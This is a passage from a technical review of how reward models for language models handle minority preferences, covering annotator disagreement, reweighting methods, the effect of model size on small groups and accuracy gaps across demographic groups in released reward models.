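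The value of $p_j$ depends on how often training runs learn the cue that identifies the group, so a 20% minority need not have $p_j = 0.2$. If 60% of runs learn to use "Quick question" in the length example, then by this theory averaging predictions gives the longer answer a probability of 0.37 on the minority's prompts, which still correctly ranks the shorter answer first. Averaging weights gives 0.53, which reverses the ranking. Ramé and colleagues did not test this. Their labels came from a language model and were corrupted at random, whereas a minority's labels follow a pattern that many runs might learn.

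### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined how often annotators disagree, and why, in MultiPref (10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs), two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers drew up ten categories of causes from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labeled 50 more from each to check how well they agreed.

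A disagreement could have several causes. Length played a part in 38% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, format in 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. This is reasonable but not certain, because they inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately with each other about them (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect). If an annotator misclicked when comparing two answers of different lengths, the result could easily be mistaken for a disagreement about length.

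They also trained reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the predicted score gaps between the two responses in 500 held-out pairs per dataset. For a model trained on HelpSteer2's merged ratings, the mean gap was 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed and 1.22 on contested pairs. It was 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The model therefore scored responses almost as far apart when annotators strongly disagreed as when they agreed.

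Small score gaps did not identify contested pairs, although they should have. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, every single-score model got between 0.40 and 0.49 at picking out the contested pairs. These included two released models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, but their training data differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the merged label didn't help. Models that predict a spread of scores did better. Keeping the votes is therefore necessary but not sufficient for preserving disagreement.

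### Giving minority examples less weight

Some researchers deliberately reduce the influence of minority tastes. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) work with image generators trained on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They define "minority samples" to include both annotators' errors and valid but niche preferences. In one example, the dataset records a preference for one of two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat, but 18 of the 25 people they asked preferred the other.

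Their method, Adaptive-DPO, compares the verdicts of several versions of the model from different stages of training. It calculates $c$, which is high when these versions reject the recorded label, and $s$, the variance of their verdicts. Each example then gets the weight

$$W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1\,s\,c}$$

With $k_1 = 10$, the value used for the smaller of the two image models, an example with $sc = 0.3$ has a weight of 0.25. If all of a 20% minority's examples had this weight and everyone else's had a weight of 1, the minority's effective share would fall to 6%. Because the formula multiplies $s$ and $c$, an example that every version rejects by the same amount keeps its full weight. A minority preference might therefore avoid being down-weighted if the model rejected it consistently.

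Reversing 20% of the labels at random lowered the ordinary method's score on ImageReward, an automatic measure of image quality, from 0.16 to 0.00. Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34 on the same corrupted data and 0.43 on the original data. Replacing each label with the majority vote of the human annotator and four automatic scorers gave a score of 0.32. These scorers estimate general appeal, so they can't measure what people with niche tastes lost.

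Researchers in this field often test methods by randomly flipping preference labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does this for a method that learns lower weights for suspect pairs, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does it for one that trains on graded judgments. Passing this test shows that a method tolerates random errors, but not that it preserves the preferences of a group whose disagreement follows a pattern.

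### Majority votes on hate speech

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half. In 43% of the contested test posts, they disagreed only on whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

The researchers trained three classifiers built on BERT, an older language model. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from the proportion of votes each label received. The third had a separate output to predict each of 106 annotators' labels, and the researchers averaged those predictions.

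| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, contested posts | Mean confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Proportions of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers must fix the problem by changing how they collect labels. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, because they appear to use the majority label as the correct answer, so a classifier that predicted the dissenter's label would count as wrong. Averaging the 106 outputs also merges the annotators' judgments again, as the researchers acknowledge. The confidence figures are more useful, since they show that training on majority labels makes a model more confident on contested posts.

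Annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions, which allowed a check for careless reading. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, some of them exactly the same words. Inattention is therefore a less likely explanation, although annotators may still have misunderstood the categories. Muhumuza and colleagues caution that three votes per post cannot separate real differences from noise. They also stress that they tested one boundary in one dataset with one family of models, and that extending the finding to reward models is a hypothesis.

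### The case for removing noise

Many votes are unreliable. Wang and colleagues cite average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. Fatigue and misunderstanding surely account for part of the disagreement.

Some votes may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 public opinion study in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. They argue that annotators behave similarly when a task forces them to choose. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. This noise does not average out, so leaving it in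 can distort what a reward model learns. Because their filter removes annotators only for contradicting themselves, a consistent minority should pass it.

Cleaning the labels can also help minorities, because each mistake matters more when a group has few labels. Ivey and colleagues built a model, NUTMEG, that estimates annotators' reliability but allows each group to have its own correct answer. On real ratings of politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's output predicted the groups' ratings better than classifiers trained on the raw votes. Even simple majority voting often helped. The difference was not significant on ratings of offensiveness, perhaps because the demographic groups did not explain much of the disagreement.

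### Data that can separate mistakes from preferences

Xu and colleagues call separating real variation from error a practical challenge, but annotator identifiers make it much easier. In the length example, a member of the minority has a 94% chance of picking the shorter answer in at least three of five similar pairs, compared with 6% for a member of the majority. Developers can therefore identify most of the minority from five votes per person, even though the minority was nearly erased when five different people voted on one pair.

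Someone who clicks at random would also have a 50% chance of picking the shorter answer at least three times. Asking the same person twice helps too, because a random clicker reverses their choice 50% of the time, compared with 32% for someone who follows a preference 80% of the time. The difference is modest, so developers need a fair number of repeats. They can also change the order of the responses or the wording of the question. None of these checks detects people who consistently interpret the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

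Developers can see how contested a pair is if they collect several votes on it and keep those votes separate. In a simulation by Ivey and colleagues, five votes per item were enough to recover a group's labels with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of annotators. A group making up 10% would have needed more than fifteen votes per item. When five annotators are chosen at random for each item, 59% of items get no vote from a group that small, so recruiting more of its members is more efficient than collecting more votes from everyone.

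A language model can supply the votes more cheaply. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) sampled ten votes per pair from Llama-3 70B and trained a reward model to leave a larger score gap where the votes agreed. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between its predictions and human estimates of how people would split rose from 0.57 to 0.63. But ten samples from one model are not the judgments of ten different people, and a better estimate of the overall split still does not show who holds the minority view.

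Some datasets link votes to people. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses two of them, PRISM (about 40 pairs per person) and part of Community Alignment (about 180). On Community Alignment, reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, most of whom had joined in a later recruitment wave. A filter that rejects votes a model fails to predict would probably remove a disproportionate share of this group's votes. When votes are linked to people, developers can count whose votes a filter removes before they train on the rest.

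## Does a larger model serve minorities better?

Even if data cleaning leaves the minority's votes in place, a larger model can learn to treat the minority differently only when the prompts or responses give some sign of who is judging. Much of the research on model size and small groups is about image classifiers, and its results look contradictory at first.

### Classifiers that learn a misleading shortcut

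Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that larger networks can do much worse on a small group. They used CelebA and Waterbirds, the image datasets from the weight-decay experiments, where a network can do well on average by recognizing the person's gender or the background. This shortcut fails for blond men and for water birds on land, each about 1% of the training data.

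The researchers offset the imbalance by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that every group counted equally, and then varied the model's size. On CelebA, their narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images. Networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%, though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, they froze a pretrained network and varied how many random combinations of its features the last layer could use. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and was at least 42.4% for every model that fit all the training images.

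They explain that a large network can memorize examples, fitting them through accidental details that don't carry over to new cases, and that training favors solutions that memorize as little as possible. In one of their simulations, 90% of the 3,000 training examples come from the majority. The shortcut is almost free of noise, while the genuine features give the right answer only about 84% of the time. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorize the 300 minority examples, while one that relies on the genuine features has to memorize the 16% of all examples that those features get wrong, or about 480. The shortcut requires less memorization, so the large model uses it and fails on new minority cases. A small model can't memorize 300 examples, and because those examples carry extra weight, relying on the shortcut would raise its loss too much.

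When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, or replaced the shortcut with noise, larger models did better on the worst group too. They also proved that, in a linear setting where the majority supplies 99.95% of the data, a large enough model can have a worst-group error of at least two thirds while a small model's error stays below a quarter.

Part of the problem is that giving minority examples extra weight stops working once a linear model can fit every example, because training to convergence then leads to the same solution whatever the weights are. Discarding majority examples still works, because the shortcut then fits a smaller share of the training data. A wide network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten points lower than the best network trained on all the data with extra weight, and its average error was no higher.

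Strong weight decay also helped the large models trained with reweighting, because it kept them from fitting every example. It did not help models trained without reweighting to minimize average loss. Those models did badly on the worst group at every size, with errors above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Increasing model size did harm by cancelling the benefit of reweighting, which these models never had.

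### Larger pretrained networks

Developers usually train reward models on average loss, without group labels. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied classifiers trained this way and found that increasing model size did not hurt performance on the worst-performing group in any of their settings. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network, some pretrained and some trained from random weights.

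Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds, where going from 18 to 152 layers cut the worst-group error by about 18%. They also did better on MultiNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The shortcut there is that words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Size made almost no difference on two CelebA tasks or for networks that started from random weights.

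These findings are compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' flat results under ordinary training. Their CelebA network started from random weights, and their Waterbirds model could only recombine frozen features. Pham and colleagues repeated both setups with similar results. The clear gains came from enlarging whole pretrained networks, which suggests that better features help a small group more than extra adjustable parameters do. By the same reasoning, enlarging a reward model's pretrained backbone might help minorities in a way that widening the scoring head on a frozen backbone would not.

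Increasing model size brought modest gains compared with using group labels. Ordinary training gave worst-group accuracies of 39% on Waterbirds, 58% on CelebA's blond-hair task and 68% on MultiNLI. Earlier researchers had reached 85%, 88% and 78% by using group labels to minimize the worst-served group's loss.

### Groups that need different predictions

In all these experiments, one rule is right for everyone. A blond man has blond hair by the same standard as a blond woman. Groups with opposing preferences need different predictions for the same pair of responses, which is closer to the case that Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) analyze in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*

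In their setup, a person's outcome is a weighted sum of features plus noise, with weights $\beta_0$ for the minority and $\beta_1$ for the majority. Both groups have the same distribution of features, and group membership is not an input to the model. The model learns one weight for each of $N$ random nonlinear functions of the features. The researchers conclude that increasing $N$ past the number of training examples generally improves or stabilizes predictions for the minority.

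A larger model can reduce the error that comes from noise and limited data, but it can't give both groups the right weights when the context is hidden. Suppose the majority is 80% of the population, the majority's weights $\beta_1$ and the minority's weights $\beta_0$ are exactly opposite and have length 1, and the features are scaled so that predicting zero for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1. With unlimited data, the best single set of weights is the average, $0.8\beta_1 + 0.2\beta_0 = -0.6\beta_0$. Its error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the majority and $1.6^2 = 2.56$ for the minority, so the minority would be better off with a model that predicted zero for everyone.

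Maity and colleagues call their setup a worst case because, if the groups' features had different distributions, a large model might be able to tell the groups apart and in effect fit each one separately.

Their theory also has an exception, because adding parameters to a plain linear model with little noise made predictions for the minority worse. The researchers found this unsatisfactory because it disagreed with experiments on deep networks, so they switched to a random features model. Since they chose that model partly to match the experiments, its agreement with those experiments is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be.

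| Study and setting | One rule for both groups? | Effect of a larger model on the small group |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, equal weight per group | Yes | Much worse once it fits every example |
| Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training | Yes | Poor at every size |
| Pham and colleagues, pretrained | Yes | Better on two datasets, unchanged on two tasks |
| Pham and colleagues, random starting weights | Yes | Unchanged |
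| Maity and colleagues, random features | No | Generally better |
| Maity and colleagues, linear with little noise | No | Worse |

The harmful result in the first row depends on training until the model fits every example. Reward models are usually trained on each comparison only once, so they have little chance to memorize it. The result is mainly a warning to developers who give a minority's comparisons extra weight and then train for many passes over the data.

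As with weight decay, a method that trains models to ignore group cues could help on Waterbirds but erase the minority's preference in the length example.

### Reward models trained on a mix of datasets

In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), Zeng, Dai and colleagues measured how training on mixed data affects the accuracy of reward models of different sizes. They combined five sets of comparisons: the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, answers from the question-answering system WebGPT, and summaries. For each size, they trained one model on the mixture and a separate model on each of the five datasets. The accuracies below are unweighted averages over the five test sets, and the gap is the single-dataset accuracy minus the mixed-data accuracy.

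| Model | Single-dataset accuracy | Mixed accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.5% | 62.6% | 2.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 65.4% | 64.0% | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.4% | 70.1% | −0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.9% | 70.9% | −0.1 |

This experiment is close to the capacity test, with datasets in place of groups of people, and its results fit the capacity explanation. The smallest model lost accuracy on four of the five datasets when it was trained on them together. At 7 billion parameters the average drop in accuracy had disappeared, and increasing the size to 13 billion added less than a point. The trend is clearest for harmlessness, which often conflicts with helpfulness. Mixing the datasets lowered accuracy on harmlessness by 4.5 points at the smallest size, then by 4.1, 2.1 and 0.9 points as size increased.

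The largest drop in the average gap came between 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, where the model family also changed, so better pretraining may account for some of it. The near-zero average at 13 billion also depends on WebGPT, one of the smaller datasets, where mixed training gained 4.9 points. On the other four datasets, the mixed model was 0.6 to 1.6 points worse. The test sets contain 900 to 2,400 comparisons, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

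The "diverse preferences" in this study are different datasets, which limits what we can learn from it about minorities. The prompts largely reveal which standard applies, as Siththaranjan and colleagues found with HH-RLHF. Zeng and colleagues also resampled the data to about 40,000 comparisons per dataset, so no dataset was in the minority. Their result shows that a larger model can learn several standards when the inputs distinguish them and each has plenty of examples. A group that supplies a tenth of the comparisons and gives only faint cues about which standard applies could fare much worse.

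### Calibration and the MORE method

Increasing model size did not improve calibration in the same way. The table gives the calibration error, averaged over predictions grouped by confidence, for the same models and for a method called MORE.

| Model | Single dataset | Mixed | Mixed, with MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
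| Llama 2 13B | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

The mixed model's error was about 1.5 times that of the single-dataset models at 1.4 billion parameters and twice theirs at 13 billion. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless argue that a larger reward model reduces the harm from mixing, partly because the difference in error between ordinary training and MORE narrowed at 13 billion. But it narrowed mostly because MORE's error rose from 0.046 to 0.050, while the ordinary model's barely fell.

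They attribute poor calibration to "over-rewarding", a tendency to give some responses extreme scores. This can't fully explain the harm from mixing datasets, because the most extreme score gaps on the helpfulness and harmlessness tests were usually larger in the single-dataset models.

Better calibration over the whole population is also no guarantee for a minority, as the 80/20 example showed.

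MORE, short for multi-objective reward learning, tries to learn what the datasets share. Each training batch contains 16 comparisons from each dataset. The method computes the gradient $g_i$ of each dataset's loss with respect to the last layer, meaning the direction and size of the change that dataset calls for. It then chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda}\Big\lVert \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

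Training uses these weights to compute the batch's total loss. When the gradients from two datasets point in the same direction, the combined gradient can't vanish, so the model learns what the datasets agree on. The weights can cancel out gradients that point in exactly opposite directions.

We can apply MORE to the length example by treating the two groups as two datasets. The small model has a single length weight $w$ for everyone, which we start at $w = 0$. The majority's gradient is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$ and the minority's is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. With equal weights on the two groups, the combined gradient is zero, so $w$ never moves and the model predicts 50/50 for both. A model trained the ordinary way would predict 0.74 for everyone. MORE avoids reversing the minority's preference, but the model learns neither group's preference, and the method requires knowing which group each comparison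 came from.

MORE changed accuracy little and lowered calibration error at every model size. Zeng and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of four chatbot responses, then trained the chatbot on those picks. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on MORE's choices in 44% to 45% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary model's choices in 32% to 34%. These tests covered helpfulness and harmlessness in general, so they don't show how MORE affects a group with unusual tastes.

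### Fifteen million votes

A much larger experiment found little benefit from scale on questions of taste. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The reply with more net votes in each pair counted as the preferred one. All three models came from the Qwen2.5 family and were trained on the data in a single pass, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better.

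The researchers sorted their tests into three kinds. On adversarial tests, where one response contains a planted error or misses the point, loss fell steadily with more data for every model size. On objective tests, such as mathematics and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving, while the smallest model did not improve on any. On subjective tests, based on the judgments of website visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4, loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, and the two larger models did about equally well.

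Wang and colleagues suspect that style is responsible. As the models grew and saw more data, their predictions depended less on length and formatting, while many of the judges still favored long, heavily formatted answers. To check this, the researchers fitted a formula that combined each model's scores with the differences in length and formatting. After this adjustment, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human judgments but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's. More training data still brought no improvement, which the researchers leave as an open question.

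They found further support when they used the reward models to choose among 256 responses from a chatbot. The chosen responses became shorter as training continued. An AI judge instructed to value concise answers gave the choices rising ratings until about 10 million training comparisons. Another judge, told only to choose the best output from a human perspective, rated the largest model's choices highest after 600,000. More training had moved the model toward one taste, for concise answers, so whether it seemed to improve depended on the judge.

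Another possible explanation is that StackExchange's vote totals merge many people's judgments into one label per pair, so a larger model can become better only at predicting which reply gets more votes. The voters may also differ from the judges in the subjective tests. Topic seems to matter less, since a model trained only on the mathematics forum predicted website visitors' choices as well as one trained on all of StackExchange.

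Disagreement among the judges also limits what any single score can achieve, as in the 80/20 example. If 65% of people prefer the first response in a typical pair, the lowest possible log loss is 0.65. Once a model reaches this limit, increasing its size can't lower the loss further, and if it becomes overconfident and predicts 90%, its loss rises to 0.87 with no change in accuracy. Overconfidence probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the style analysis also refitted the scale of the scores and the trend with more data stayed flat.

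As a baseline for its fine-tuning experiments, WorldPM trained the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets, without the forum data. The table compares their accuracy, adjusted for style, on votes from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena and on five tests with known answers.

| Training data | Human votes, 7B | Human votes, 72B | Known answers, 7B | Known answers, 72B |
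|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 63.3% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 63.2% | 65.1% | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 73.5% |

A tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy on human votes by 1.4 to 2.0 points, whatever the training data. On questions with known answers, the gain grew from 1.1 points with the smallest dataset to 5.2 with the largest. We would expect this pattern if human votes depend partly on information the model doesn't have. It could also mean that predicting taste requires different training data. These averages don't show whether accuracy rose or fell for any minority.

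### When the shorter answer wins

One WorldPM analysis comes closer to measuring a minority preference. It separates held-out StackExchange pairs in which the longer reply won from the less common pairs in which the shorter reply won. Early in training, the model ordered 82% of the longer-reply pairs correctly but only 57% of the shorter-reply pairs. Accuracy on the longer-reply pairs then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the shorter-reply pairs kept rising with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

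A model that favors short replies will do better where voters preferred the shorter reply, but worse where they preferred the longer one. It didn't do worse there, so the model must have learned to recognize when a shorter reply is better. Larger models also relied less on length overall, although at every size the model's choices depended on length more than the voters' did.

The order of learning resembles that in the length example, where stopping training early left the minority's preference reversed. A model trained on far fewer than WorldPM's 15 million comparisons may likewise still rely heavily on the more common pattern when training ends.

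However, these unusual comparisons don't necessarily come from unusual people. The same voters might prefer a long explanation of one problem and a short answer to another. A model can learn when most people want a short reply and still fail people who always want one.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) largely remove the problem of hidden context by writing each preference into the prompt. They built 1,097 test cases, each with four responses to the same request. The responses differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each one, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the most suitable of the four, then paraphrased the prompt twice. In one case, a user preparing legal documents wants a precise definition of armed robbery, while another has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop.

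Each of the four responses is correct equally often, so a model that ignored these prompts and always chose the same response would be right 25% of the time. The best of 24 models was right 49.27% of the time, which is about what a model would score if it followed the user's preference perfectly on a third of the prompts and ignored it on the rest.

That best result came from Qwen3-235B, a general language model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the four responses. A trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, did almost as well. The full results allow a rough comparison of sizes within the Qwen3 family:

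| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to rank all four responses | 33.7% | 49.3% |
| Prompted to score each response from 1 to 10 | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| Prompted to say whether each response is good | 44.3% | not tested |
| Trained as a reward model (Skywork) | 49.2% | not tested |

With the same method, the larger model scored 13 to 16 points higher. Size may not account for all of the gain, because the 235-billion-parameter version is a later release whose training may have differed in other ways. The scoring method also counts ties as mistakes, which explains how the small model could score below chance. If the larger model simply gave fewer ties, its gain in the second row would overstate how much better it modeled the preferences.

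Replacing the ranking prompt with a trained reward model raised the 8-billion-parameter result by 15 points, as much as using a model nearly thirty times larger. Training also made a difference at a fixed size, as five reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored between 39% and 47%. These figures support Zhou and Li's conclusion that limited capacity is not the only reason models fail their test.

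The results don't rule out a capacity effect in trained reward models, because every single-score reward model in the test had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The highest achievable score on the test is also uncertain. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, with a manual check of 20% of the cases, so some prompts may not favor the intended response. The best models of late 2026 are also considerably more capable than the ones tested.

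RMGAP measures whether a reward model can act on a stated preference. It has no minority defined by a smaller share of the training data, but a model needs this ability to serve a minority through cues in the prompt. If a reward model misses an explicit request for a plain explanation half the time, it will probably miss subtler cues, such as a user's vocabulary, more often.

### An experiment with a known minority

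Zeng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Zhou and Li did not train reward models of several sizes on data in which a known share of people holds the minority preference. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the minority's share in the experiment with simulated elementary school students and PhD students, but they used a single model size. Repeating that experiment with several model sizes would measure the effect of capacity directly.

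Researchers could train several sizes from one model family on the 10:1 mixture, along with a minority-only model at each size. They would do this on two versions of the data, one in which every prompt reveals the reader's level of education and one in which none does. If capacity is the bottleneck, the gap between the joint and minority-only models should shrink with size in the first version and stay wide in the second. If it stays wide in both, researchers could next vary the regularization or the number of minority examples. A third version at 1:1, with the same total number of comparisons, would show how much of the small model's failure depends on the minority's share.

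The test set would have to be larger than usual. Researchers need roughly 800 minority comparisons on pairs where the groups disagree to detect a five-point difference between two model sizes at accuracies near 50%. If the minority supplies a tenth of the data and the groups disagree on 30% of pairs, a random test set would need about 27,000 comparisons to include that many. Collecting extra comparisons from the minority on disputed pairs would take far less labeling.

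## How accurate released reward models are for different groups

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from studies that test released reward models for differences between groups. Some measure group accuracy, which is how often a reward model picks the response that people in a group picked. Others measure how a reward model scores text about a group, or how its score for a response changes when the prompt says that the user belongs to the group.

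A reward model can be accurate for a group but biased in how it scores text about that group, or the reverse. Suppose older users like short answers and a reward model favors long ones. Its accuracy for older users will be low even if it scores every sentence about age without bias. Another model might take half a point off any text that mentions older people and still rank the answers to their questions exactly as they would. Of these two measures, only group accuracy can show that a model has erased a group's preferences.

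### Agreement with people in different groups

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine released reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on PRISM, in which roughly 1,500 participants scored several responses to their own prompts and answered questions about their background. The paper used the scores to form pairs of responses and counted how often each reward model ordered a pair as the participant had. For each characteristic, such as age, it reports the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The table summarizes these gaps across the nine models.

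| Characteristic | Mean gap (points) | Range across models | Models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 |
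| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |

These gaps probably overstate the true differences between groups, because the difference between the highest and lowest of several noisy figures grows with the number of groups. If ten religions had the same true agreement of 60% and 200 comparisons each, we would expect a gap of about 11 points by chance. For two groups with 10,000 comparisons each, we would expect about half a point. In the study, chance could easily explain one model's 10.1-point gap by religion (p = 0.22), but not another model's 4.4-point gap by age. The significance tests probably overstate the evidence too, since they treat each comparison as independent although one participant can supply dozens.

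The evidence that accuracy differs between groups is most convincing for ethnicity and location, where the gaps are moderate and significant for nearly every model. Li and colleagues also found that participants' preferences differed most by religion, location and ethnicity. They suggest that the people who label preference data are unevenly spread across the world, but they had no records of who labeled the data for these nine models.

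They write that larger models tend to be fairer, but caution that the models' training data also differed. Their figures give this claim little support. The gap, averaged over the nine characteristics, is 5.9 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 5.5 for the 3-billion one, 4.4 to 6.4 for the five with 7 or 8 billion, 6.6 for the 13-billion one and 5.0 for the largest. Two of the 7-billion-parameter models share a base model, yet their gaps differ by 1.2 points, more than the 0.9-point difference between the smallest and largest models.

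### The consistency ceiling

A gap in accuracy between groups doesn't show that a model is underfitting. The members of one group may answer less consistently or disagree more among themselves, in which case no reward model could predict their choices well. A group may also have supplied too few training comparisons for any model to learn its preferences.

Repeated judgments can tell us how much accuracy is possible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a person picks their usual favorite with probability $p$, two choices agree with probability

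$$q = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2q-1}}{2}$$

With $q = 0.68$, this gives $p = 0.80$, so a reward model that always picked the favorite would still get about a fifth of the choices wrong.

This calculation assumes that people are equally consistent on every pair. At the other extreme, they might be certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Their choices would still agree 68% of the time, but the best possible accuracy would be only 68%. The consistency ceiling, the highest accuracy any model can reach, therefore lies between 68% and 80%. With only 75 comparisons, the 68% has a sampling error of at least five points. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may be ties instead of reversals, which would make the ceiling somewhat higher.

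The same formula gives a group's ceiling if $q$ is the rate at which two different members agree about a pair. A divided group has a lower ceiling than its individual members, because a model that is given only the group has to make the same prediction for members who disagree.

Suppose a reward model orders 70% of the majority's comparisons correctly but only 60% of a minority's. The table shows four minorities for which this could be true, assuming people are equally consistent on every pair.

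| Minority | Same person agrees when asked twice | Two members agree | Highest possible accuracy | Model trained on the group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 58% | 58% | 70% | 62% |
| Divided | 75% | 54% | 64% | 61% |
| Few examples | 75% | 75% | 85% | 62% |
| Lost in joint training | 75% | 75% | 85% | 78% |

For the inconsistent minority, the joint model's 60% accuracy is halfway between guessing (50%) and the ceiling (70%). If the majority's ceiling is 85%, the model's 70% accuracy for that group is 57% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. This correction removes most of the ten-point gap between the groups. The divided minority may contain two smaller groups with real and opposite preferences. The joint model could be erasing those preferences, but its accuracy for the minority as a whole can hardly improve.

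The minority with few examples has a high ceiling, but even a model trained only on its data falls well short of it. Training that model on more of the group's comparisons would show whether too little data is the cause. If its accuracy stayed at 62%, the model might lack features that reflect what the group cares about. The last row is the only one where training on everyone's data loses accuracy that the same kind of model can reach when trained on the group's data alone. The gap $G(c)$ there is 18 points, and the capacity test could show whether a larger joint model closes it.

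Li and colleagues made neither correction, so some of their gaps could come from differences in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues did find inconsistent scoring in PRISM. In 20% of the 683 cases where the same person scored nearly identical exchanges twice, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. However, in a different dataset of harm ratings, they found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference in consistency between people. If this also holds for preferences, unequal consistency probably isn't the main reason for gaps between demographic groups.

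The ceiling also affects how to interpret overall accuracy. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on PRISM that ordered 64% of the comparisons correctly for people who were not in the training data, about three points more than a model with 0.5 billion parameters. That small gain from a fourteenfold increase in size resembles WorldPM's result on human votes. If PRISM's ceiling were also between 68% and 80%, the larger model would be 47% to 78% of the way from guessing to the best possible accuracy. This estimate is rough because the repeated judgments behind that range came from different people and different comparisons.

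### Matching a group's opinions

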